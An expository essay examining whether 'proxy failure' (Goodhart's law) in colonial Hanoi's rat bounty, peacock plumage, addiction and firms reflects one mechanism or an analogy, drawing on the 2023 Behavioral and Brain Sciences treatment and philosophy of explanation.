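# Proxy failure in biology, neuroscience and economics: one explanation or an analogy

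## Proxies, goals and the question of a common mechanism

Proxy failure is the drift of a measure away from the goal it stands for once rewards depend on that measure. A school that drills its pupils for a standardised test can raise their scores without teaching them much more. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argued that the same thing occurs in animal courtship and drug addiction, where nobody sets a test or tries to cheat on one. The paper begins with the example of a bounty on rats.

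In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began to pay rat catchers for every corpse they delivered. Over the following months the number of corpses grew exponentially, but the rat population underground seemed unaffected. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails alone and opened the scheme to all residents, at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in, but people then noticed live rats without tails in the city, perhaps left alive so that they could breed. Some residents had also begun to farm rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

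John and colleagues describe such cases in a fixed set of terms. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to something else; in Hanoi it was the colonial government. The *goal* is the state the regulator seeks to bring about, here a smaller rat population, although the article's view of what the officials wanted is open to dispute. The *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on, here the people who brought in rats. The *proxy* is the agents' output that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, at first corpses and later tails. *Regulatory feedback* is the reward, punishment or selection that depends on the proxy, here one cent a tail. The officials could hardly avoid using a proxy, since nobody could count the rats continuously, and even a count would not have shown whom to pay. "Failure" is used loosely, as in "market failure", and means only that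 the proxy diverges from the goal to some degree.

These definitions reach well beyond colonial administration. An agent needs neither awareness nor intentions, only several ways of producing the proxy that feedback can influence. A regulator is any entity with "an apparent goal". The same vocabulary therefore fits cases that look nothing like each other:

| | Hanoi, 1902 | Peafowl | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
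| Regulator | Colonial government | Peahens choosing mates | The brain circuits that rank possible actions |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Fit offspring | The person's fitness or wellbeing |
| Agents | People delivering rats | Peacocks | Neural representations of actions and stimuli |
| Proxy | Corpses, then tails | Plumage | Dopamine signals |
| Feedback | One cent a tail | Matings | Stronger synapses |

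In the biological and neural examples, nobody decides to cheat. Peacocks inherit their plumage. In addiction, the agents are patterns of neural connections that compete for attention and time. A drug that raises dopamine strengthens the patterns that lead to drug use, whether or not the drug benefits the person.

### Many names for one pattern

The best-known name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from a 1979 paper by the social scientist Donald Campbell on evaluating social programmes, also covers damage to the activity being measured. It holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to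 corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Both problems occurred in Hanoi, where the tail count stopped tracking dead rats and the farms added live ones.

Scholars in other fields found the same pattern independently and gave it different names. In macroeconomics it is called the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a government acts on a statistical regularity. The McNamara fallacy refers to the American use of body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War. Economists speak of a cobra effect when a bounty on dead snakes produces more snakes, and in 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about goal displacement in bureaucracies. John and colleagues provide a table of some two dozen examples, from monetary policy to embryo selection.

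These separate discoveries are weaker evidence for a single underlying principle than their number suggests, because all the named rules just mentioned concern people who respond to an authority's incentives, and economists would expect those cases to resemble each other. Biologists had studied dishonest signals in animals, but Dakota McCoy, one of the four authors, and the biologist David Haig tied Goodhart's law to ecology only in 2020. As far as the four authors know, nobody had made the connection to neuroscience before them. The independent rediscoveries therefore mostly cover one kind of case, and the extension to ecology and neuroscience rests on arguments that the four authors made or helped to make.

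They wrote that it was unclear whether the phenomena in their table have only superficial similarities or derive from "some fundamental unifying mechanism", and they set out to show that there is such a mechanism. In their account, whenever a regulator rewards or selects agents on an imperfect proxy, pressure arises that tends to make the proxy approximate the goal less well. Oliver Braganza, the last author, went a little further in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), where he spoke of a fundamental principle of information theory or control theory. He also said that the principles behind the cases are well accepted in almost all the disciplines concerned, that the novelty lies in bringing them together, and that the next step would be to see whether the mathematical models from the separate disciplines can be unified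 too. The burden of proof therefore lies on the claim of a common mechanism. Evidence that test scores can mislead, or that drugs act on dopamine, supports individual rows of the table but does little to show that the rows belong together, and in 2023 the mathematical models had yet to be unified.

The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes contested papers in an unusual format called open peer commentary. After ordinary peer review, the journal put the accepted version online on 26 June 2023. Scholars from any discipline could then propose short replies, and submissions had closed by 10 August. The editors choose among the proposals, and the journal prints the target article, the commentaries and the authors' response together as a "treatment". The printed treatment came out in 2024 and fills 56 pages, of which the target article and the journal's front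 matter take up fewer than twenty. Braganza told the University of Bonn that the editors look for an interesting and diverse set of commentaries, so the number of friendly and hostile replies doesn't measure opinion across the disciplines. It also matters, for anyone reading the treatment as evidence, that the authors have the last word.

### Three tests

Hardly anyone doubts that Hanoi residents farmed rats or that addicts neglect their health. Three tests can settle how such cases are related, which reviewing them one at a time cannot. The first, same mechanism, is whether the same kinds of cause and effect link proxy, feedback and divergence in each case. The second, transfer, is whether a result established in one field yields a correct and non-obvious prediction in another. The third, exclusion, is whether the framework specifies in advance where proxy failure will not occur. A framework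 can pass one test and fail another, and each test rests on a different part of the philosophy of explanation.

### Same mechanism

"Mechanism" has a demanding sense in the philosophy of biology. On the mechanistic accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys, a scientist explains an outcome by identifying the parts that produce it, their arrangement, and the steps they go through. The standard example is the nerve impulse, which scientists explain by describing the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. The original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the impulse gave a role to the opening and closing of channels, but Carl Craver, a leading defender of this view, still counts it as a "mechanism sketch" because it left out the molecules responsible.

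No single mechanism could cover both Hanoi and addiction by Craver's standard, since coins and rat farms share no parts with dopamine and synapses. John and colleagues concede that the physical mechanisms vary from case to case and write that a set of structural features recurs. They are therefore using "mechanism" in a looser sense, which has its own problems. Scientists in many fields use the word as a term of approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation, it is an open question whether natural selection, for instance, has enough in common with the nerve impulse for one model of explanation to fit both.

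James Woodward's interventionist account gives a more workable standard. Roughly, C causes E if some clean experimental change to C would change E, and an explanation is good to the extent that it shows how E would have differed had C been different. Hooke's law, F = −kX, relates a spring's restoring force F to its extension X and stiffness k. We can use it to work out how the force would differ at many other extensions. For example, doubling the extension doubles the force. If the spring is stretched too far, it breaks and the law no longer applies. Woodward calls a relation invariant over the range of changes under which it continues to hold.

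Goodhart's law can be restated in these terms. Before anyone paid for dead rats, the number that people killed was presumably a fair guide to the city's losses of rats, and the payment was the intervention that broke this relation. An interventionist would next ask what changes the size of the break, and whether the same things change it everywhere. One could raise the reward, add a second measure, or make the proxy harder to fake. If each of these changes affects the gap between proxy and goal in the same direction among schoolteachers, peafowl and neural circuits, and for corresponding reasons, then the cases share a causal structure even though they share no parts. Raising the stakes is an obvious candidate for a change with such a consistent effect. John and colleagues report that many writers link high stakes to greater pressure on a proxy, but the writers they cite for this all study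 human institutions.

A long list of cases does not help with this test. Suppose we use "and" to join Galileo's law, that a falling body gains speed in proportion to time, to Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. The combined law applies to more systems than either law alone, but it tells us nothing more about the pressure of a gas than Boyle's law does. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock concluded that greater scope alone does not make an explanation deeper. A rule about a neural circuit in one species would explain that circuit no better if ten other species also had it. Likewise, adding peacocks to the table does not help us understand the Hanoi bounty unless studying them reveals something the bounty depended on that nobody had noticed.

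Defenders of a common mechanism can draw a strong reply from physics. Magnets and fluids are made of different materials, yet they behave in remarkably similar ways near their critical points (for a magnet, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism). Physicists explain this with a technique called renormalisation, which shows that most microscopic details make no difference to the shared behaviour, while a few features, such as the system's dimension and symmetry, do. Batterman and Rice (2014) generalise from cases like this in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a very simple model can explain the behaviour of real systems it hardly resembles, provided there is an account of why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant. If proxy failure is like that, the lack of shared parts between Hanoi and the brain is no objection to a common mechanism.

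Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to model how predator and prey populations rise and fall, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Philosophers disagree about how deep an explanation the equations give. Michael Strevens considers them shallow on their own because the underlying physical processes differ so much. Angela Potochnik replies that working scientists seem content with the equations as they are.

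Batterman and Rice's argument depends mainly on its proviso. Renormalisation is a calculation that identifies which features matter and which do not. Lange (2015) objected in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that their account threatens to collapse into the view they reject, on which a model explains because it shares features with the systems it models. The dispute makes limited difference to proxy failure, because pointing to a resemblance and calling it structural is not enough on either view. If Lange is right, a defender of a single explanation has to name the shared features and show that they explain the failures. If Batterman and Rice are right, the defender has to show why all the other features are irrelevant.

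### Transfer

Analogies are respectable in science, so calling proxy failure an analogy is not a criticism. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines two cases as analogous when their parts stand in the same relations to one another, even if the parts themselves have nothing in common. John and colleagues claim to have found something very close to this, with regulators, proxies and agents standing in the same relations in a government, a bird population and a brain. Showing that the structure recurs therefore establishes a good analogy. Explaining all the cases at once requires more, and the most telling evidence would be a successful prediction. As Gentner also points out, people use analogies to carry conclusions over from one case to another, and those conclusions can be checked.

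Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, introduced the standard way of setting out arguments from analogy in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates it with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. One column lists Earth's features and another lists Mars's, with matching items side by side. The known similarities, such as orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and having moons, form the *positive analogy*, a term from John Maynard Keynes (1921). The known differences, such as the length of the year, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of known features of Earth that Mars is not yet known to have or lack. In Reid's day these included life, and Reid concluded that Mars might well have it too. Hesse also asked how the items within a column are related. For example, having moons lends little support to Reid's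 conclusion unless moons have something to do with life.

The table above comparing Hanoi, peafowl and addiction has the same layout with an extra column, and its rows are the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the way changes spread, since a Hanoi resident could learn the tail trick from a neighbour in a day, whereas plumage changes by inheritance over generations. It also includes the officials' ability to cancel their scheme, which peahens lack. Any new knowledge would come from the neutral analogy. For example, the officials changed the proxy when corpses became a nuisance, which suggests asking whether choosy females also change what they look for over evolutionary time. Only evidence about animals can settle that.

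Some analogies have passed this kind of test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was screening synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials in animals and eventually in people confirmed this. Engineers have even predicted the stresses in a twisted beam by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Other analogies have guided research for years and then failed. Nineteenth-century physicists long treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually showed that atomic spectra have an entirely different explanation. The acoustical analogy had organised research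 in the meantime, so its popularity was not evidence that it was true.

The prediction has to be non-obvious for a similar reason. If biologists' own theories already lead them to expect some animal signals to be deceptive, Goodhart's law adds no evidence by leading to the same expectation. A result about, say, examination systems would count if it led ornithologists to predict something they had not expected, and they then found it.

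### Exclusion

Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation seems well suited to defending a single account of proxy failure. Kitcher, who championed the theory from 1981 onwards and defended it at length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), held that scientists explain by deriving descriptions of many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. The model case is Newton's laws of motion and gravity, where one pattern yields both the fall of a stone and the orbit of Mars once the masses, positions and velocities are filled in. Unlike Woodward, Kitcher counts breadth in an explanation's favour, but only if the pattern is also stringent, meaning that it tightly restricts what may go into its blanks. A loose pattern that anything fits does not unify the phenomena it covers, however many there are.

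Kitcher recognized that an argument pattern can seem to unify facts without explaining them. One example is the pattern "P, therefore P", with the instruction that P must be one of the conclusions that Newton's pattern yields. It has as many conclusions as Newton's pattern, and its restrictions are formally just as tight, but it only repeats each fact it is meant to explain. Kitcher called such unification spurious and in 1981 proposed a test for it, which is to loosen the instructions for filling the blanks as far as grammar allows. If the pattern can then yield any sentence whatsoever, its vocabulary was "idling" and the unification is spurious.

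Kitcher's test does not work, as Gijsbers (2011) showed in *Explanation and determination* with two examples. The pattern "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon" is circular, but it passes because it can only produce conclusions about size relative to the moon. The test also rejects sound explanations, such as that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. Gijsbers grants that a rival theory of unification, by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, does exclude circular patterns, because repeating a fact does not reduce the number of facts that scientists must accept without deriving them. In practice, anyone who shares the worry that prompted Kitcher's test can ask what a proposed unifying pattern rules out.

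The question has some force for proxy failure. If a proxy drifts from its goal, that counts as proxy failure. If it stays close, it might still have been under pressure that some constraint held in check. The two propositions that John and colleagues put forward allow for both outcomes. They hold that feedback on a proxy creates pressure towards divergence, and that divergence follows when nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure. If a critic could find no outcome that the propositions rule out, the words "regulator" and "proxy" would explain nothing, in much the way Kitcher had in mind.

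A theory can reasonably claim that something happens unless a constraint prevents it. Newton's mechanics does this, since a body at rest accelerates when pushed unless another force balances the push. But physicists can measure the balancing force without waiting to see whether the body moves. Similarly, a theory of proxy failure should let us identify the constraint on a proxy before we know whether the proxy has failed.

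John and colleagues do set some limits. On their account, the pressure arises only where feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents and where enough causal routes lead to the proxy without passing through the goal. They expect no divergence where the goal itself causes the proxy, as biologists assume for certain bodily signals that an animal cannot fake. They expect less divergence where the regulator is itself under selection. Braganza's example, in an interview with the University of Bonn, is a firm that goes out of business because its internal performance indicators lead it to make unusable products. Whether these are real exclusions depends on whether an observer can recognise an unfakeable signal, or a regulator under enough selection, by something other than the proxy still tracking the goal.

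## The case for one mechanism

Whether those exclusions are real depends on the argument behind them, which John and colleagues summarize in three propositions. Proposition A is that a regulatory system with a goal will typically pursue it through one or more proxies. Proposition B is that feedback on the proxy creates pressure, and proposition C is that the proxy diverges from the goal when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure. Because the propositions don't refer to people, money or cheating, the same argument can apply to both a colonial bounty and a synapse.

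### Why regulators need proxies

A regulator that could reward the goal itself would never face proxy failure. John and colleagues think few regulators can, because they are limited in what they can observe and foresee, and in how they can choose.

They call this limit on observation *legibility*, a term from the anthropologist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify society to measure and control it. Hanoi's living rats were illegible in this sense. A workable proxy has to be legible to the agents too. The rat corpses met both requirements, since officials could count them and residents knew what each was worth.

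Regulators also have limited foresight. A proxy that captured a complex goal perfectly would require a model of every consequence of everything an agent might do. John and colleagues compare this model to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can calculate the whole future. Natural selection could not have prepared the brain for every chemical that might one day raise dopamine levels. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), a forerunner of the 2023 article, gives an example from academic publishing. A journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but that information doesn't exist yet, and universities make hiring decisions using publication records that lack it.

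The last limit is that a regulator has to choose. If it ranks options consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it behaves as if it had given each option a number. A peahen may take in the size, colour and movement of a tail, but she mates with one male rather than another. John and colleagues conclude that consistent choice implies a proxy on a single scale, however many inputs it has. Nothing in the system needs to calculate the number, and researchers may have to infer it from the choices, as economists do with utility and biologists with fitness. John and colleagues also grant, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, that some goals, especially those of whole societies, cannot be put on one scale.

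Poor observation and poor foresight explain why a proxy is imperfect, and the need to rank explains why feedback has a single quantity to amplify. Proposition A is the easiest part of the case to accept, since it would be surprising if peahens could inspect a male's genes or if an employer could observe everything an employee contributes.

### When feedback creates pressure

An imperfect proxy can stay equally imperfect forever, so Proposition B depends on the two conditions that John and colleagues set for pressure. There must be consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to have many causal routes to the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal, or many routes to the goal that are at least partly independent of the proxy.

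They illustrate the complexity condition with a small causal diagram that sorts actions or traits into three groups. Those labelled c1 contribute only to the goal, c2 to both the goal and the proxy, and c3 only to the proxy. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage c2. But the reward is the same however an agent produces the proxy, so activity tends to shift towards c3, which may reduce c1.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours with a class. An hour of open discussion (c1) adds three units of learning and no marks on the test. An hour of ordinary lessons (c2) adds two units of learning and two marks, and an hour of test drill (c3) adds three marks and no learning. A teacher who spends four hours on discussion and six on lessons produces 24 units of learning and 12 marks. If the school then starts paying the teacher by marks and the teacher replaces discussion with drill, marks double to 24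 and learning halves to 12.

If an hour of drill instead adds only one mark, a teacher who wants marks will give ten ordinary lessons, which produce 20 units of learning and 20 marks. Learning still falls from 24 to 20 because discussion has gone, even though nobody has used a trick. If discussion had added only one unit of learning an hour, the class would have started from 16 and the incentive would have raised learning. So whether rewarding a proxy does harm depends on how much each kind of activity yields and how much effort it takes the agent. The diagram alone doesn't show this.

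To fill this gap, John and colleagues observe that actions serving only the proxy often seem to be easier for agents. They cite a history of the Hanoi bounty and a 2016 model of academic science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath. According to Braganza, the model's central assumption is that some practices will always raise output by sacrificing rigour. The premise is plausible, but it is supported only by one historical case and one model that assumes it, and both concern people.

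The paper also gives general reasons why complexity should make proxy failure worse. A more complex system has more ways to fail, and its regulator will find it harder to trace every action to all its consequences. Its relationships tend to be less stable and less linear, so a few actions may raise the proxy enormously while damaging the goal. Even a blind search by mutation will find such actions eventually. A proxy also develops under a finite set of conditions, while the possible future conditions are endless, so random change alone should weaken its link to the goal. Feedback then steers the search towards conditions in which the link breaks, as when people in Hanoi began breeding rats for their tails once the tails had a price.

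All this supports the hypothesis that the greater a system's causal complexity, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to reach the goal. John and colleagues say this "remains to be rigorously tested" and describe their diagram as illustrative. The Hanoi case doesn't quite fit the diagram, which would need an extra arrow to show that breeding rats worked directly against the goal.

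### What can hold the pressure back

Proposition C allows several outcomes short of failure. A proxy may inflate and still be useful, for example when agents compete for rank and all produce more of the proxy each year while the best remain on top. A regulator may also tolerate a noisy proxy because better information would take too many resources to get. At the other extreme, the scheme may collapse, as the bounty did, which stops the proxy from drifting further.

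John and colleagues deliberately model agents as if they pursued only the proxy, and treat anything else the agents care about, such as a teacher's wish to teach well, as another constraint on that pursuit. Braganza had earlier explored this in a computer simulation of human competition. Selection between competitors would by itself have made every practice serve only the proxy, but an individual incentive to pursue the shared goal could limit this process.

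One of the authors' corollaries uses proposition C in reverse. They suggest that if a system shows persistent proxy failure, its opposing pressures may be weak. That is a sensible guess about a badly run institution, but as a general rule it would fail the test of exclusion.

### The same roles in three fields

The target article works through neuroscience, economics and ecology in detail. Next to the addict and the peafowl there is now a firm, and for each case John and colleagues name both the typical failure and the forces that limit it:

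| | Brain | Firm | Peafowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Circuits that rank possible actions | Management | Peahens |
| Goal | The organism's fitness or wellbeing | Profit, firm value or a mission | Fit mates and offspring |
| Agents | Competing neural representations | Employees and departments | Peacocks |
| Proxy | Dopamine signals and synaptic strengths | Performance indicators | Plumage |
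| Typical failure | Addiction and harmful habits | Indicators rise at the firm's expense | Deceptive or runaway signals |
| Limits on failure | Self-control, laws, social rules | Monitoring, mission, market selection | Compensatory behaviour, natural selection |

The economic case is the most familiar. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. A large bank began to reward branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. Both examples fit the diagram easily, since the manager wants c2 and the employees find c3.

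In ecology, John and colleagues examine the red, orange and yellow colours that many female birds and fish prefer in a mate. Males make these colours from pigments called carotenoids, and many biologists regard them as honest signs of quality, either because they take a lot of resources to produce or because they depend on a healthy metabolism. But some male fish have evolved substitute pigments that may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that trap light, making them look more colourful without extra pigment. Females cannot always tell the difference, so these traits are examples of c3.

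The target article's most original ecological example is the American opossum. In 1920 Carl Hartman watched 18 newborns reach a pouch where they competed for 13 teats. The target article newly interprets this race as the mother's test of quality, with speed as the proxy. On this interpretation, newborns succeed by growing very strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body, so a weaker infant with good forearms can beat a healthier one.

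The neural case was also new, and it needs the most interpretation. Unexpected rewards and other striking events cause bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the synapses of the representations that seem responsible. John and colleagues draw on the neuroscientists Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman, who described the dopamine signal as a "scalar estimate of consensus" about value, combined from inputs across the brain. This makes it a proxy for value on a single scale. Many addictive drugs raise this signal directly, and repeated use dulls the system's response to it, so the user needs larger doses and everything else loses value by comparison.

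Calling this a failure presupposes that addicts' behaviour can conflict with their goals. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy denied this in 1988, treating addiction as rational and drug use as revealing what the user prefers. On that view dopamine hasn't diverged from the user's goals, and John and colleagues acknowledge that the view rules out neural proxy failure by assumption. Their own account works with fitness, utility or wellbeing as the goal, provided the goal isn't defined as whatever the person ends up doing.

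### Why nobody needs to cheat

John and colleagues use an idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner to connect deliberate behaviour, such as a typist tapping one key all lunchtime, with processes that involve no awareness, such as those in a synapse. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981) describes a kind of causation found only in living things and the machines they make, in which the consequences of something determine whether it recurs. Natural selection was the first example that scientists recognised. Organisms with certain traits leave more offspring, so those traits spread. Operant conditioning, the process by which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, works on a single animal within its lifetime. Skinner added the evolution of cultures, in which practices persist because of their effect on the group.

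John and colleagues infer from this that behaviour is a selection of actions, much as evolution is a selection of traits. Reinforcement, competition and natural selection all amplify some variants and suppress others according to their results. If selection depends on the proxy, the variants that produce the most of it will spread, whether or not anything in the system understands why. They add that they don't endorse Skinner's behaviourism. They say they speak of goals and hacking in nature for convenience, on the teleonomic principle that one may describe a system as if it had purposes.

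Smaldino and McElreath's model shows how proxy failure can arise among people without any gaming. Laboratories compete on publication output, and successful ones pass on their methods. The model "does not assume that anyone actively alters their methods in response to incentives". Less rigorous methods still take over under most plausible circumstances, because the laboratories that use them publish more and train more successors. A scientist in such a system could be sincere. The process is recognisably the same in peacocks, with plumage in place of publications. This is the best argument that the human and animal cases belong together, because it shows that the human cases do not depend on cheating.

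Skinner's idea explains why a rewarded proxy increases, but not why the goal should suffer. That still depends on whether c3 is available and needs few resources. Skinner hints at an answer when he notes that selected behaviour works well only under conditions like those in which it was selected. John and colleagues use the same idea when they compare a proxy's finite past with its open future.

### Treadmill, cascade and appropriation

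The target article then derives three consequences that should appear wherever the conditions hold. It counts them as part of the case for a single mechanism, since a resemblance between fields would give no reason to expect the same further effects in each.

The *proxy treadmill* is a cycle in which agents find easier ways to produce the proxy and regulators respond by demanding more of it or something new. Dakota McCoy and David Haig introduced the idea in 2020 for conflicts between mothers and embryos. Early in pregnancy, primate mothers once relied on luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. After what appear to be several rounds of this contest, embryos now produce enormous amounts of the mimic, and mothers have come to require it at those levels. John and colleagues expect a treadmill to show instability, escalation (more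 of the same proxy) and elaboration (altered or additional proxies). In schools, test scores would inflate (escalation) and the criteria would expand to include extracurricular activities (elaboration).

The treadmill is broader than Fisherian runaway, a process named after the biologist Ronald Fisher in which a male trait and the female preference for it are inherited together and reinforce each other. A treadmill requires only a conflict of interest, such as the one between low-quality males and choosy females. Fisher's reasoning still helps explain why a proxy can survive after it stops being informative. A peahen who preferred small tails would have sons whom other peahens rejected. McCoy and Haig compare her to Princeton University, which tried on its own to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

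The *proxy cascade* is the claim that selection at the top of a hierarchy limits proxy failure at every level below. John and colleagues imagine a company that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make, so the proxy at each level becomes the goal of the level beneath. Staff may keep calls short to raise the count and lose sales as a result. If revenue falls, the department's managers have a reason to intervene. If they don't, and profit falls far enough, the firm goes bankrupt and its bad proxies disappear with it. John and colleagues see a similar relation between natural and sexual selection, because a male whose ornaments are too cumbersome will not survive to display them. They present the biological versions as initial ideas that need much more research.

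*Proxy appropriation* occurs when a higher-level system uses proxy failure at a lower level for its own goals. The artificial sweetener aspartame is an example. Receptors on the tongue detect sweetness by binding to molecules that fit them, and the body in effect uses this binding as a proxy for nutritional value. Aspartame also fits these receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugars, so sweetness no longer tracks energy. This is a failure by the receptor's evolutionary standard, but it serves the goals of people who buy sweeteners to get the taste without the calories.

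Appropriation can also work against the person. John and colleagues suggest that when companies sell fast food that disrupts signals between gut and brain, they profit from the consumer's neural proxy failure. How one interprets both examples depends on whose goal one has in mind. John and colleagues acknowledge this, and the point became central once the commentaries came in.

### What the authors concede and how they responded

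While writing the target article, John and colleagues realised that formal models of proxy failure tend to be specific to their own fields. They admit at the end that they could not say how these models relate to each other or what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. They also doubted whether equilibrium models, which economists and ecologists commonly use, suit a process that may never settle. These admissions, and the untested hypothesis about complexity, are hard to reconcile with Braganza's remark to the University of Bonn that the findings were "already pretty solid".

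Formal work on the general problem has continued. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes several cases, including a benign one in which the proxy stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adopts the term "proxy failure" and examines a model in which maximising a simplified proxy pushes everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible value.

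In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), Braganza, John and colleagues replied to 20 commentaries by 35 authors. They said they had worried that the similarities might be superficial, and that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". They wrote that the commentaries had "confirmed our main proposition" that the cases reflect one core phenomenon. Many commentators supplied further examples, from psychological testing to social media, but more examples are not evidence of a common cause, so this conclusion is too strong. The response also narrows the original claim or makes it more exact on several points.

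Some commentators objected that particular cases are not failures once one picks the right goal. Pernu, for example, described addiction as a success for the dopamine system. Braganza and colleagues reply that there is no single correct goal, and that proxy failure exists only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. They accept that one can always find some goal by which a system isn't failing. This answers the objection, but it means that an observer can no longer identify proxy failure in a system without first deciding what the system is for. An analyst would have to fix the goal before looking at the outcome, because otherwise any result could count as a failure relative to some goal.

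Bartlett had warned against equating people's selection of actions, which can be intentional, with the selection of traits in evolution. The response says this was never the intent and claims only a "functional equivalence", enough to explain why proxy failure can occur in both domains.

The most useful refinement distinguishes open from closed proxy failure. In *open* failure the proxy was poor to begin with, while in *closed* failure it gets worse because agents are optimising it. Only closed failure fits the original definition and propositions A to C. The practical advice can also be opposite, since relying more heavily on a poor but stable proxy may still help, but doing so with one that agents are already exploiting tends to make things worse. The same case can be open or closed depending on the goal. Higgins and colleagues had complained that psychologists use test scores without checking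 that they measure the trait in question. Braganza and colleagues call this open failure if the goal is to understand the trait, and closed failure if the goal is to publish valid measurements, because competition for journal space favours simple scores over well-checked ones.

Braganza and colleagues kept the single scale. They declined to extend the framework to rules of thumb and spoken requests, as Burns, and Ullman and Bridgers, had proposed, because a proxy with a magnitude lets researchers connect proxy failure to the mathematics of optimisation. Sacco, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, raised a harder problem: a system may follow several proxies at once and never reconcile them. If the body ranks drinks one way for water and another way for carbohydrates, no single scale need represent its choices. Braganza and colleagues conceded that such a system would not meet the condition of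 consistency on which they had based the single scale. They also accepted that a varied and changing set of proxies can reduce the risk of failure or slow it down. The need to choose therefore implies a single scale only for regulators that choose consistently, which organisms may often not do.

*Proxynomics*, a new word in the response's title, names a proposed field that would bring together what different disciplines know about proxy failure. So far it consists mainly of shared vocabulary and a list of trade-offs, such as the one between a measure that is easy to read and one that is accurate. It builds on Braganza's "proxyeconomics" of 2022, which covered competition in human societies. That paper distinguished social proxies from the signals that economists and ecologists study, arguing that nothing automatically keeps social proxies truthful. In the 2024 response, John and colleagues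 go further and ask whether proxy failure is "something akin to a natural law of goal-oriented systems". The collected examples are poor evidence on this question, because John and colleagues and most of their commentators were looking for proxies that had failed.

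## The case that one name covers different mechanisms

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. The psychologist Bruce Burns pointed out in a commentary that it has all four parts of a proxy system. The person's decision-making system is the regulator, its goal is to estimate a frequency, memory is the agent, and ease of recall is the proxy. But ease of recall does not become a worse guide the more a person relies on it. Heavy news coverage of shark attacks may lead people to overestimate the danger, but the error doesn't grow each time somebody uses the shortcut.

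Burns's other example is a rule for treating heart attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a racing heartbeat. If a hospital imposes this rule, the hospital is the regulator, the doctor is the agent, and the rule is a proxy for saving lives. The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, because blood pressure can be high for more than one reason. Again, nothing suggests that it gets worse with use.

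If the four terms fit these cases as well as they fit Hanoi, then describing a new case with them tells us little about how it works. John and colleagues can answer that their framework also requires feedback that has consequences for the agents, and nothing rewards memory for making examples easy to recall. On this reading, heuristics slightly support the framework, because they lack both the feedback and the drift. The support is only slight because, as Burns remarks, people would probably have abandoned any rule of thumb that stopped working, so the familiar ones are the ones that lasted.

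Other commentators used the term more loosely. Claire Robertson and colleagues describe human attention as a regulator that uses alarming stimuli as a proxy for danger, and they count attending to a false threat as proxy failure. This is an ordinary false alarm with no feedback, so it doesn't fit the original definition. They also apply the term to a process that has feedback and does fit. Social media companies promote whatever holds attention, so users who want an audience have a reason to post threatening material, and the feed fills with things people say they don't want to see.

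### When agents have goals and when they do not

Burns thinks heuristics last because the regulator's and the agent's goals do not conflict. Doctors, for example, want to save patients much as hospitals do. In Hanoi, rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if residents had cared as much as officials did about reducing the number of rats. Burns therefore attributes proxy failure to the conflict between the two parties' goals, and suggests that the remedy may be to bring those goals closer together rather than to find a better proxy.

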